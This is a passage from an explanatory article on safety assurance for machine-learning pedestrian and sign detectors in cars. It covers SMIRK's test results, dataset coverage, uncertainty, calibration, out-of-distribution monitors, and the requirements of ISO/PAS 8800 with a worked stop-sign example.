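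SMIRK therefore shows that a small team can carry out the whole method, but not that the resulting system would be safe on a real road. It also shows that publishing a safety case is useful, because outsiders can count the scenarios themselves and compare the limits.

### What missing groups and wrong labels do

The SMIRK results also give some idea of what happens when a group, in this case children, is missing from the training data. Beyond 80 m, SMIRK missed the child in 24% of the pictures and the two adults in about 0.03%. Within 80 m, it missed the child in 0.6%. Borg and colleagues explain the difference by the small number of pixels a distant child fills, and they note that the requirements do not apply beyond 80 m. They did not train a second network with children in the data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of leaving children out from the effect of the child's small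 size in the image.

The network alone missed the construction worker in 54 of about 67,600 pictures. With the safety cage, that number rose to 2,600, while for the businesswoman it rose only from 74 to 87. Size cannot explain the construction worker's result. The training data contained nobody dressed like him, so the cage probably treated him as something other than a pedestrian.

All the additional misses occurred within 50 m. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close pictures should show the worker, which puts his miss rate there at almost 9%, above the 7% limit. The average of 3.2% hides this, and the article checks the limits separately only for the child. One simulated figure is weak evidence about real construction workers, but the result shows why developers should apply each requirement to each group.

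Wrong labels are harder to study with SMIRK because the simulator draws the outlines that serve as labels, but one picture still counts as an error because a stray pixel below a pedestrian's arm made the reference outline much too large. Radlak and colleagues suspect that missing labels may limit the published results on KITTI, a popular collection of real driving pictures, but they did not measure the effect.

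Label errors affect testing as well as training. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, a miss rate of 2%. The annotators overlooked another 100 people in dark coats, and the detector misses all of them. The test counts those 100 misses as correct, so the measured miss rate stays at 2% when the true rate is about 3%. Collecting more pictures would not help if the same annotators labelled them in the same way.

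### Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800

By 2024, this way of treating data had reached the standards. Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a life cycle for datasets. ISO's free preview shows only the headings, so the examples below illustrate what each step would ordinarily involve:

| Heading in clause 11 | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Dataset safety analysis | Ask which flaws in the data could make the car hit someone |
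| Dataset requirements development | Require pictures of construction workers at all distances |
| Dataset design | Decide where, when and with which cameras to collect them |
| Dataset implementation | Collect and label the pictures |
| Dataset verification | Check that the dataset meets its requirements |
| Dataset validation | Check that it suits the roads where the car will drive |
| Dataset maintenance | Add electric scooters when they become common |

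The safety analysis takes up about six pages of ISO's August 2024 draft, more than any other step. This emphasis makes sense because a developer who starts by collecting pictures may not notice that a group is missing until the tests, or at all if the test data have the same gap.

Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS supported the work on ISO/PAS 8800, but they do not say which clauses it influenced. The headings of clause 11 are worded similarly to the data stage of AMLAS, but this does not prove that one came from the other.

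### Conditions that nobody listed

All these methods are limited because developers can measure coverage only over conditions that someone has thought to list. A dataset can contain all 4,096 combinations of six conditions, for a coverage figure of 100%, and still include no one on crutches because mobility aids were not among the six. This is the same problem as SOTIF's Area 3, but within the dataset.

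Longer lists of hazards help because developers don't have to start from nothing. Radlak and colleagues cite a project that had identified 1,470 individual hazards for computer vision. But developers cannot cover all the combinations of so many hazards, and the list contains only those its compilers thought of.

Defenders of the approach reply that the list can grow after release. Simon Burton, then a safety expert at Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018) that a perfect assurance argument is impossible at design time. Developers therefore need to monitor the system in the field to find weaknesses in the model and errors in their assumptions about the environment. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for helping to diagnose prostate cancer. Hazards emerged in use that its designers had not identified, including a correct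 diagnosis with too little of the diseased tissue marked. The discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

Adding a condition to a list doesn't take much work if developers aim for pairwise coverage. A seventh condition with four values raises the number of full combinations from 4,096 to 16,384, but the number of pairs only from 240 to 336. Most of the work is relabelling old pictures, since nobody recorded the new condition the first time.

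The reply is sound but has two limits. First, field data reveal a weakness only after it has occurred in a car driving around real people. Second, the mistake has to be noticed. If the detector misses someone and nothing happens, the recording looks like an empty road unless another sensor, a driver or a later review contradicts it.

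## 2017 to 2024: research on uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Developers can learn from a missed pedestrian only if somebody notices the miss, and by then the car has driven past. Ideally, the car would recognise at that moment that its detector's output is unreliable, and slow down. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers worked on methods for this and studied how much they can add to a safety argument.

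### Why a detector can be wrong and confident

A classifier usually gives a percentage with each answer. The network calculates a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into percentages. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the camera shows a person in a wheelchair, the training data contained no such pictures, and the scores are 1 for "pedestrian" and 5 for "no pedestrian". Softmax converts these scores into 1.8% and 98.2%.

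The second figure reflects only the difference between two scores, so it is weaker evidence that nobody is there than it appears. The percentages for the classes must add up to 100%, so they cannot show that the picture resembles nothing in the network's training data.

Training tends to inflate the figure further. It adjusts the network to give correct answers higher percentages, so the gap between the scores keeps widening even after the network classifies every training picture correctly. Doubling the two scores above would raise the confidence from 98.2% to 99.97% without changing the answer.

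In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) use "silent failure" to mean a confident wrong output without a crash or an error code. Diagnostics built for ISO 26262 do not detect it, because nothing in the car is broken.

### Noise and ignorance

BMW's engineers apply the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to a whole car, but it also applies to a single picture. In heavy rain, a distant figure may fill so few pixels that nobody could tell whether it is a person or a post. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training pictures will not remove it. The uncertainty about the wheelchair is epistemic, and the developers could reduce it by adding training pictures of wheelchair users.

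One way to separate the two is to use an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to give the same answers on familiar pictures because training pushed them towards those answers, but their answers may differ on unfamiliar pictures, which the training data didn't cover.

Entropy puts a number on this. If a network gives a probability *p* that there is a pedestrian, the entropy of its answer is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). It is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the network is certain either way. For an ensemble, the total entropy is that of the averaged probability, and it splits exactly into two parts:

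total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

The average entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement for epistemic uncertainty. With two networks, the split works out like this:

| Probability of a pedestrian (network 1, network 2) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
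| 90%, 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, the picture is ambiguous to both networks, and a better camera would probably help more than further training. In the second, the networks give opposite answers with high confidence, which suggests that the training data did not settle the question. The average probability is 50% in both rows, so a developer who looked only at the average could not tell the two cases apart.

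The last row is the dangerous one. If there is a pedestrian, both networks are wrong in the same way because they were trained on the same data, with the same gaps, and the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty.

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee add a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which arises when the engineers' model of the world is incomplete. If the model's list of road users omits electric scooter riders, no set of probabilities over that list describes a scooter rider correctly.

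### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the detections it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. To check this, developers sort test detections into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that is correct. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Detections in bin | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
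|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 500 | 95% | 89% | 6 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of detections: 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 points. This detector is overconfident in every bin.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, in which developers divide the raw scores by one constant that they choose using separate data. With a constant of 2, the 98.2% confidence in the wheelchair example drops to 88%. The answer is still "no pedestrian", because dividing both scores by the same number cannot change which is larger.

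Confidence scores can also have a low calibration error and still be nearly useless. Across the three bins, 76.5% of the detections are correct, so a detector that gave each one a confidence of 76.5% would have an error of zero, but its scores would not help distinguish correct detections from wrong ones. The measure leaves out pedestrians the detector missed entirely, and it holds only for pictures like those in the test, so a detector calibrated in summer may be badly overconfident in snow.

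### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise inputs that are unlike the training data. Every method calculates a novelty score for the picture and raises an alarm above some threshold. The methods differ in where the score comes from:

- **Softmax confidence.** The baseline method treats a picture as unfamiliar if the network's highest percentage is low. It needs no extra software, but it fails on the wheelchair, where the confidence is high.
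- **Feature distance.** The late layers of a network describe each picture with a long list of numbers, called features. Pictures of the same class form clusters, and the score is the distance from a new picture to the nearest cluster, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads.
- **Ensembles.** The score is the disagreement between the members. Five networks take about five times as much computing as one. A cheaper substitute runs a single network several times and switches off random parts of it each time.
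- **Reconstruction.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Developers train it on the same pictures as the detector, without labels, and it usually rebuilds unfamiliar pictures poorly.

Researchers compare methods with two main measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For the second measure, testers set the novelty threshold so that the method flags 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, and count how many familiar ones it flags by mistake.

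Driving researchers often run tests on pictures of roads containing objects that were not in the training data, such as lost cargo or animals, and score each pixel separately. A false-alarm rate of 1% means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels in a full-HD picture. Their effect on the car depends on whether they are scattered or form a person-sized patch in its lane.

### False alarms at ten frames a second

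A monitor that detects 95% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones has an AUROC of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, if the novelty scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. In a car that checks ten frames a second, this monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, or 1,800 times an hour.

Unfamiliar frames are also rare. Suppose they make up one frame in 10,000. In a million frames, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 530 is justified. AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar frames are.

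Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a run of three would occur about every 14 minutes and a run of five about every 94 hours. But false alarms, like missed pedestrians, tend to persist from one frame to the next. Waiting for two more frames also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 m. To limit false alarms to one every ten hours without waiting, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003% per frame.

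### What the car does with a warning

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a model's inputs, outputs or internal state while the car is driving and can trigger a safe response. The simplest kind checks whether the image is usable. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, describes a step that rejects images if they are too dark or noisy or show signs of camera damage. A rejection can put the whole vehicle into a safe state.

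Yang and Wang list three kinds of response: a controlled stop, a switch to a backup system, and a reduced service in which the car slows down, keeps a greater distance and alerts the driver. The choice of response determines how many false alarms are tolerable. A false alarm is a nuisance if the car only slows slightly, but if it makes the car stop hard on a motorway, it causes the event that the brake study rated ASIL D.

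In *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki adds the option of narrowing the operational design domain during the drive, so that the car continues only in conditions its sensors and software can still handle. His architecture also has a second path that finds obstacles with a laser sensor and no machine learning. One drawback is what he calls the "plastic bag" problem, in which this path also registers a harmless bag as an obstacle.

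Yang and Wang connected a monitor of this type to YOLOv4, a widely used pedestrian detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The monitor checks whether the detector, once it has classified an object within 30 m as a pedestrian, keeps detecting that object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. It does not measure novelty. The check needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time.

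| Simulated runs | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic, clear visibility | 100 | No false alarms |
| Rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians | 100 | The detector broke the rule in 31 runs, and the monitor noticed 29 of them |

In one run, glare from a low sun hit the camera and the detector stopped detecting a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised an alarm when the track disappeared.

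The detection rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs. If each run lasted a minute, that would mean one false alarm every 28 minutes. A greater limitation is that the rule applies only after the detector has recognised someone as a pedestrian, so the monitor cannot track a person the detector never recognises.

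An uncertainty wrapper is software around a finished model that uses the situation, not the model's own confidence, to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. Developers group separate test pictures by conditions such as light, rain and distance, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each group. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is 0.1% for a group of 3,000 daytime pictures without an error, but 5% for a group of 60 rainy-night pictures without an error. In the car, the wrapper looks up the bound for the current conditions.

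A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside the conditions the developers intended. If that probability is 2% on a sunny day, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or 2.1%. Unlike a softmax percentage, the wrapper's figure has a statistical basis that an assessor can check. But an average over "daytime, dry, 30 m" can still completely hide poor performance on wheelchair users.

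### Seven sources of uncertainty

All these monitors watch the finished system. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, looked further back and asked where the uncertainty comes from. They treat perception as a kind of measurement. Engineers who measure a length do not know its true value, so they estimate how far off they could be and list every source of error. Czarnecki and Salay proposed the same discipline for a trained detector and identified seven factors:

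| Factor | Example for a pedestrian detector | Way to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | Developers disagree on whether someone on a skateboard is a pedestrian | Expert review, disagreement between annotators |
| Coverage in development | Hardly any pictures of crowds at night | Counts of labelled conditions, field tests |
| The scene | A parked van hides most of the person | Distance, lighting, share of the person hidden |
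| The sensor | The camera's resolution is too low | Tests with varied sensor properties |
| The labels | Annotators draw the outline in different places | Comparison of several annotators |
| The model | Nobody knows what the network has learned | Confidence measures such as ensembles |
| Operation | A camera is out of alignment | Frequency of unfamiliar inputs |

In his slides, Czarnecki adds that developers may need up to six independent labels for one object, and that flies on a laser sensor can make its data unlike the training data.

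The factors affect one another. If the concept is vague, developers are unsure which scenes to collect and annotators label them inconsistently, and both problems carry over into the model. An ensemble mainly measures the sixth factor. If all its members learned from the same wrong labels, they will agree on the wrong answer.

This analysis is meant to produce a requirement that limits uncertainty. One of Czarnecki's sample requirements is that the system detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 m and half a second, locate them to within 0.5 m, and miss them with a probability of at most one in a billion. By the rule of three, developers would need three billion independent encounters without a miss to demonstrate that miss rate with 95% confidence. Czarnecki and Salay did not measure how large each factor is or how the factors combine, but named both as next steps.

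### Uncertainty about the argument itself

Developers can also use a monitor as evidence in the assurance argument before the car goes on sale. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a monitor catches 90% of those misses, they can argue that both miss only 0.1% of pedestrians. The argument holds only if the monitor performs as well on the road as it did in the tests.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) trace uncertainty to the environment and the task, the observations (for a trained model, its data), and the technical system, including the model. These three kinds of uncertainty contribute to a fourth, assurance uncertainty, which is a lack of confidence that the assurance argument is complete and valid.

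They describe an "assurance gap" between the failure rate that developers estimate and the actual rate on the road. Tests usually count every picture equally, but some situations occur on the road far more often than others. Suppose a detector misses 9 of 900 pedestrians by day and 10 of 100 at night. The test gives a miss rate of 1.9%. If 40% of real encounters happen at night, the rate on the road is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. Developers can correct this estimate because they recorded which pictures were taken at night, but they cannot correct for a condition that nobody recorded.

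The second cause of the gap is that developers cannot directly test whether the detector is good enough to keep the car from hitting people in every situation. Instead, they measure substitutes such as precision or robustness to noise and assume that good values imply safety.

To judge how serious a doubt is, Burton and Herd borrow a four-level scale from the economist Sheila Dow. Applied to the claim that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians, it looks roughly like this:

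| Level | What is uncertain | Question about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | How much do the results vary from drive to drive? |
| 2 | The estimated probability | How wide is the confidence interval around the miss rate? |
| 3 | The completeness of the evidence | Do the test pictures cover the conditions that matter? |
| 4 | Knowledge of the underlying structure | Do the developers know what makes the detector fail? |

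More test pictures narrow the interval at level 2 but may not help at level 4, where developers have to rely mostly on judgement. Burton and Herd require a strong argument to leave only mild uncertainty at all four levels.

They then question individual steps of an argument at "assurance claim points", where developers must justify the context they assume, the evidence they cite or the inference they draw. OOD detection does poorly at all three points:

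- The context assumes that unfamiliar inputs occur on the road and cause a measurable share of the failures. To show this, developers first need a precise definition of a familiar input, and for "pedestrian" they have none.
- The evidence comes from experiments in chosen conditions. Real unfamiliar inputs are rare, and it is hard to tell a failure that novelty caused from one with another cause.
- The inference is that catching unfamiliar inputs lowers the overall failure rate. Nobody can confirm this without knowing why the detector fails.

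Burton and Herd suggest targeted experiments to find out whether unfamiliar inputs lead to errors, and how often they occur. To address the lack of a definition of "pedestrian", they advise detecting every obstacle, human or not, as Salay and Czarnecki had already recommended.

They conclude that a convincing safety argument may be possible if the environment is uncertain but developers understand the system well, or if the task is simple and well defined but the network is opaque. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider such an argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. In a talk on the same work, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) used deep networks for pedestrian prediction as an example at the difficult end of this range.

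Waymo's low rate of serious crashes in city traffic, one of the most uncertain driving environments, does not necessarily contradict this verdict. Most of the evidence for that rate came from driving in service, and Burton and Herd recommend a similar approach, in which developers start with a restricted environment and task, collect observations in operation, and lift the restrictions as confidence grows. The verdict's weakness is that it gives no threshold for "highly uncertain", so a company can always describe its task as manageable. Burton and Herd list a better definition of complexity as future work.

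### Clause 9.5.2 of ISO/PAS 8800

The idea of managing uncertainty reached the standards in December 2024. Clause 9.5.2 of ISO/PAS 8800 has the title "Derivation of refined AI safety requirements to manage uncertainty" and takes up about three pages. The free preview from ISO shows only the title, but Hawkins, who sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's, summarises what the specification asks of refined requirements in general. They match part of Burton and Herd's argument closely:

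| Claim in Burton and Herd's argument | Requirement in Hawkins's summary |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are defined well enough | Refine the definition of the input space |
| The derived requirements are complete and consistent | Justify that the refined requirements ensure the original ones or prevent insufficiencies |
| The limits of the AI system are known, so the rest of the car can compensate | Report where the AI system meets its requirements for only part of the input space |

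Each refined requirement must also trace back to a specific source, such as a safety requirement for the AI system or a possible cause of an insufficiency. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends using insufficiencies found during operation as a further input.

For a pedestrian detector, a refined requirement might read: "If the novelty score stays above the threshold for three frames, the detector shall report an unknown object, with at most one false report in ten hours." Engineers can test this requirement and design the planning software to rely on it.

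ISO's August 2024 draft covers out-of-distribution (OOD) data, shifts in the data, confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification in Annex G, which is informative, meaning that companies need not follow it. The example argument in Annex B, also informative, includes assurance claim points, two of which have the same labels, S1 and E5, as in Burton's talk. A company therefore has to justify its requirements, but probably does not have to use any particular measure of uncertainty. BSI has published a proposal for a separate standard that may fill this gap, with requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems generally.

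### Known surprises, new surprises and danger

Developers need examples of unfamiliar inputs to choose a threshold and compare methods, but a monitor tuned on those examples can miss other kinds of unfamiliar input. Yang and Wang adjusted their rule using sensor faults, rain, fog, glare and hidden pedestrians. The monitor missed two failures in which the detector had classified a pedestrian as a different object, such as a statue, with high confidence, because no rule covered this error.

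One proposed addition is a rule that the detector must not classify a pedestrian as a statue. This works in the simulator, which contains the true identity of every object. A car on the road lacks that information and needs the detector to supply it. The car could check a rule that statues do not move, but this would not help with a pedestrian who is standing still.

This objection applies less to methods such as feature distance and autoencoders, which are trained only on ordinary images. But developers still choose the method and its threshold by testing on a set of anomalies. A fairer test leaves whole categories of anomaly out of this tuning. For example, developers could tune on animals and lost cargo, then report results separately for people in unusual clothing.

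The other objection is that novelty and danger are different. A bus with a new advertisement is unfamiliar but harmless, while a detector may miss a man in a dark coat at dusk even if the training data contains many similar examples. If 80 of a detector's 100 dangerous misses involve familiar situations, even a perfect OOD monitor can prevent at most the other 20.

Reacting to unfamiliar inputs can create danger, as when SMIRK's safety cage rejected correct detections of the construction worker. The danger came partly from how the system was designed to respond to a rejected detection. If it had treated the detection as an unknown obstacle and slowed down, the same alarm would only have made it more cautious.

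Defenders of monitors can also point out that no single layer has to be perfect. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) suggest a principle modelled on ALARP, that developers make a system "as certain/confident as reasonably possible". By that standard, a cheap monitor that catches some failures is worth having, provided its false alarms do not cause more harm than it prevents. Like ALARP, the principle does not specify what is reasonable.

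A monitor can also be useful without controlling the car. Nobody would accept a car that slows down 1,800 times an hour, but the car can store the flagged pictures so that developers can review a sample. Yang and Wang use recorded violations to retrain the detector and correct the rules, and Czarnecki and Salay treat the frequency of unfamiliar inputs as a measure of how far road conditions have drifted from the training data. Reviewing the pictures may let developers find the people in wheelchairs before anyone has been hurt, as long as those pictures have novelty scores high enough for the monitor to flag them.

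## December 2024: what ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800 covers an AI component from its first requirements to its monitoring on the road, and includes clause 9.5.2 on uncertainty and clause 11 on data. Its introduction and table of contents are free, and Hawkins restates many of its binding requirements in his worked example for BSI. For some other clauses, only the titles are public.

### Twelve years after the first objection

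ISO registered the project on 10 September 2021. Experts from 17 countries wrote the text in working group 14 of subcommittee SC 32, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Simon Burton, who had co-written the 2017 outline of a safety argument for perception networks, convened the group and led the project, as he says in the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024). Voting on the final draft ran from 21 August to 16 October 2024, and ISO published the document on 13 December.

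Spanfelner and colleagues objected in 2012 that ISO 26262 did not fit functions nobody can fully specify, and Salay and colleagues made their five recommendations in September 2017. ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project nine years after the first objection and published the document three years and three months later. The same subcommittee produced SOTIF in those years, which gave machine learning only a short annex.

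### What the document covers

ISO/PAS 8800 covers problems in an AI element that can make the vehicle behave dangerously. These include output insufficiencies, random hardware errors and systematic errors, such as a programming mistake that shrinks every camera image too far before the network receives it.

ISO gives two examples of AI elements, the trained AI model and the AI system. Their formal definitions are in the paid text, and ISO takes its AI terms from a general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, unless they conflict with safety terms. In practice, the AI model is the trained network, and the AI system also includes the software that prepares the camera images and processes the network's outputs. Both are part of what Hawkins calls the encompassing system, the driving platform that selects the car's actions and operates the brakes. The distinction matters because a wrong output from the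 model does no harm if the software around it catches the error.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to AI in functions that do not depend on awareness of the surroundings, which SOTIF does not cover. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. The document also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, such as a trained monitor. For some AI technology, ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient.

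ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as an assistant that writes code for the brake controller. Clause 15 does address how far developers can trust the software they use to build a model. A roadside camera that warns cars of pedestrians is outside the scope as a product, but its effect on the car is covered. The document focuses on machine learning and covers the principles of its established forms, but not the details of any particular method. ISO gives deep neural networks as an example of such a method, and most of the detectors that prompted the document are of this kind.

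ISO explains this restraint in the introduction. AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low residual risk. Developers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, which is a large departure from the graded tables of methods in ISO 26262.

### What the other two standards must supply first

ISO/PAS 8800 contains no hazard analysis, so it has no procedure for deciding, for example, whether a missed stop sign is dangerous or how many misses are tolerable. Engineers have to get those answers from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and bring them to ISO/PAS 8800 as safety requirements for the AI system. ISO 26262 also continues to apply to random hardware faults and ordinary software errors. For AI elements, the ISO draft of August 2024 adapts Part 4 (systems), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes) of ISO 26262.

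If the AI system fails a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, the developers must report this back to the engineers of the encompassing system. Those engineers might add a radar, keep the car off the road in fog, or relax the requirement and compensate elsewhere. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the exchange as iterative, since requirements may need to change during development and again after release.

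ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Werling and colleagues argue that neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF explains how to do this for Level 3 systems. A company could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still develop its detector to the wrong target.

### The life cycle

Clause 7, on management, contains a reference life cycle based on the V-model, but developers expect to go through it several times. They cannot know in advance what a network will learn, so a late test may show that an early requirement was unattainable or that another was missing.

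In clause 9, the developers turn the safety requirements they receive into requirements for the AI system. They also define its input space, which Hawkins does both semantically and syntactically. The semantic definition lists situations the system may encounter, such as rain or a half-hidden sign, and the syntactic definition lists properties of the data, such as image resolution. The developers record known weaknesses separately, together with the inputs that expose them.

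Clause 10, on design, requires developers to justify that the type of AI they have chosen can meet the requirements, and then to select measures to ensure that it does. Some measures are architectural, such as adding a second detector, and others are part of development, such as training on noisy images. Developers must argue that the combined measures are effective. They must also examine how the computer in the car differs from the one they used for development.

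The data life cycle in clause 11 runs alongside this work, and every dataset requirement must trace to an AI safety requirement.

Clause 12 separates verification, which shows whether the AI system meets its own requirements, from validation, which shows whether it achieves the original safety requirements once it is part of the larger system. Every test case needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers must derive the cases with an appropriate mix of methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as testing at the boundaries of the permitted values. Salay and Czarnecki worried in 2018 that Part 6 would make every failed test of a trained model a serious matter. In Hawkins's example, the criterion is a score over many pictures, so one missed sign does not fail the test.

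Clause 13 covers safety analysis, which identifies the causes of errors and ways to prevent them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists suitable methods, including fault tree analysis, which works back from an unwanted event to its causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works forward from a possible defect. Both are much older than deep learning. Another subclause covers analysis based on test results, which would let engineers look for common features in the images a detector got wrong.

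After release, clause 14 requires the company to collect data from the field, evaluate the risk and respond if it is too high. The company must approve any modified AI system again before it returns to the road, so a retrained network needs new approval even if its code has not changed.

Clause 8 covers the assurance argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes it as an activity that spans the whole life cycle, and clause 14 includes a periodic re-evaluation of the argument while the cars are in use.

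### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

Hawkins published his worked example in January 2025, a month after the document. It uses the same stop-sign detector as the AMLAS article. The example covers a single pass through part of the life cycle and assumes that other work deals with hardware faults. Each phase must leave behind certain work products, the documents and components that an assessor can examine:

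| Phase | Required work products | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Input space definition, AI safety requirements, known insufficiencies | A description of the ODD and three safety requirements |
| Design | Architecture, development process, finished AI component | A detector of the YOLO type and a log of design decisions |
| Data | Dataset life cycle, dataset requirements, safety analyses, evidence from each step | Five data requirements and a check of each |
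| Verification and validation | Verification report, integrated AI system, validation report | Tests of the component alone |

A vehicle-level safety analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, though the example gives no figure. Engineers divide this limit by the number of signs the car is likely to encounter over that distance to get the permitted probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures many frames of each sign, they then decide how many detections the car needs before it acts and how far from the sign it must make them.

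The example uses this to derive its first requirement, correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 m. The distance is plausible because a car braking gently from 60 km/h, at 3 m/s², needs about 46 m to stop. That leaves 34 m, or two seconds, to confirm the sign, which is 20 frames at ten frames a second.

The step from signs to frames is less secure, because a detector that misses the same ten of 200 stop signs in every frame can still satisfy the 95% requirement. To rule this out, the engineers would need a further requirement, such as a limit on consecutive misses.

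The second requirement allows false detections in 1% of frames. At ten frames a second, that could mean 360 false stop-sign detections an hour, so the car's other systems have to filter most of them out, for instance by checking the car's position on a map.

A single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, stands for all three requirements. It is based on how much the detector's box overlaps the correct box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover), not on position in metres. A box with an overlap of 0.9 could be 5% too small in width and height. If the car judged distance only by the sign's size in the picture, a sign 80 m away would then seem to be 84 m away, an error more than three times the 1.2 m that the third requirement allows.

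Hawkins recognises the problem and requires a calculation to connect the two measures. But he asks developers to show that a box that fails the overlap limit also breaks the 1.2 m limit, when for safety they need to show that a box that passes the overlap limit also meets the 1.2 m limit.

The data come next. The original collection has about 52,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign, and the team sets aside a fifth of each kind for internal tests. It then checks the collection against each data requirement:

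- The camera differs from the one on the car, but the resolution is identical and the performance comparable.
- Staff receive training before they label partly hidden signs, and others check a random sample of the boxes.
- Some warnings about wild animals are rare, so the team merges them into one class. It discards surplus speed-limit signs.
- To fill gaps, the team adds synthetic pictures, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare.

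The requirement to cover up to 1,728 combinations of conditions is the hardest to meet. The original collection has only about 1,200 pictures per kind of sign, so it cannot show every kind of sign in every combination. Some combinations may be impossible, and synthetic pictures can fill gaps, but the example doesn't include the counts needed to check whether they do.

The developers train their candidate models starting from a network already used in an autonomous truck, because the scenes are similar.

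Fog is a particular concern with this camera. In tests combined with formal verification, the selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

The evidence ends here and is not quite complete. The aim was a detector at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the example contains no human result for the same pictures and does not convert the haze level into metres of visibility. It also ends before anyone installs the detector in a vehicle. The example is useful because each number has a stated purpose, which makes these gaps easy to find. Hawkins suggests that one possible response to such a result is to renegotiate the requirement so that the car drives only up to a certain density of fog.

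### From root cause to hazard

Safety analysis depends on some idea of how errors arise. Clause 6.7 contains a causal model, and its first subclause has the title "Cause-and-effect chain". UL Solutions illustrates the chain with an animal missing from the training data. In full, the sequence might run like this:

1. Root cause: the specification of the training data omits deer.
2. Insufficiency: the network has not learned to recognise deer.
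3. Triggering condition: a deer stands on the road.
4. Error: the network reports no object.
5. Failure: the software around the network does not correct the error, so the AI system reports a clear road.
6. Hazard: the car does not brake.

Engineers can intervene at several of these links by adding deer to the specification, retraining the network, or using radar to check the road for solid objects.

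The idea has a clear predecessor in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022), which adapted an established model of computer failures to trained networks, with nearly the same links. Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, refer to such a model. Because he also led the ISO project, the model's appearance in the standard is not independent confirmation that it works, although experts from many countries had to agree to it.

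Burton applied the model to a pedestrian detector and set out the errors, causes and remedies in a table. False alarms, for example, may come from accidental patterns in the training data. A better-balanced training set reduces them before release, and plausibility checks catch some of them on the road. For wrong classifications caused by unreliable confidence values, the table lists a remedy during design but none during operation.

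The first link is the weak point. Engineers can trace a missed deer to a lack of deer pictures, but they often do not know why a network failed. Burton lists poor explainability among the factors that limit the causal analysis.

### Numbers and judgement

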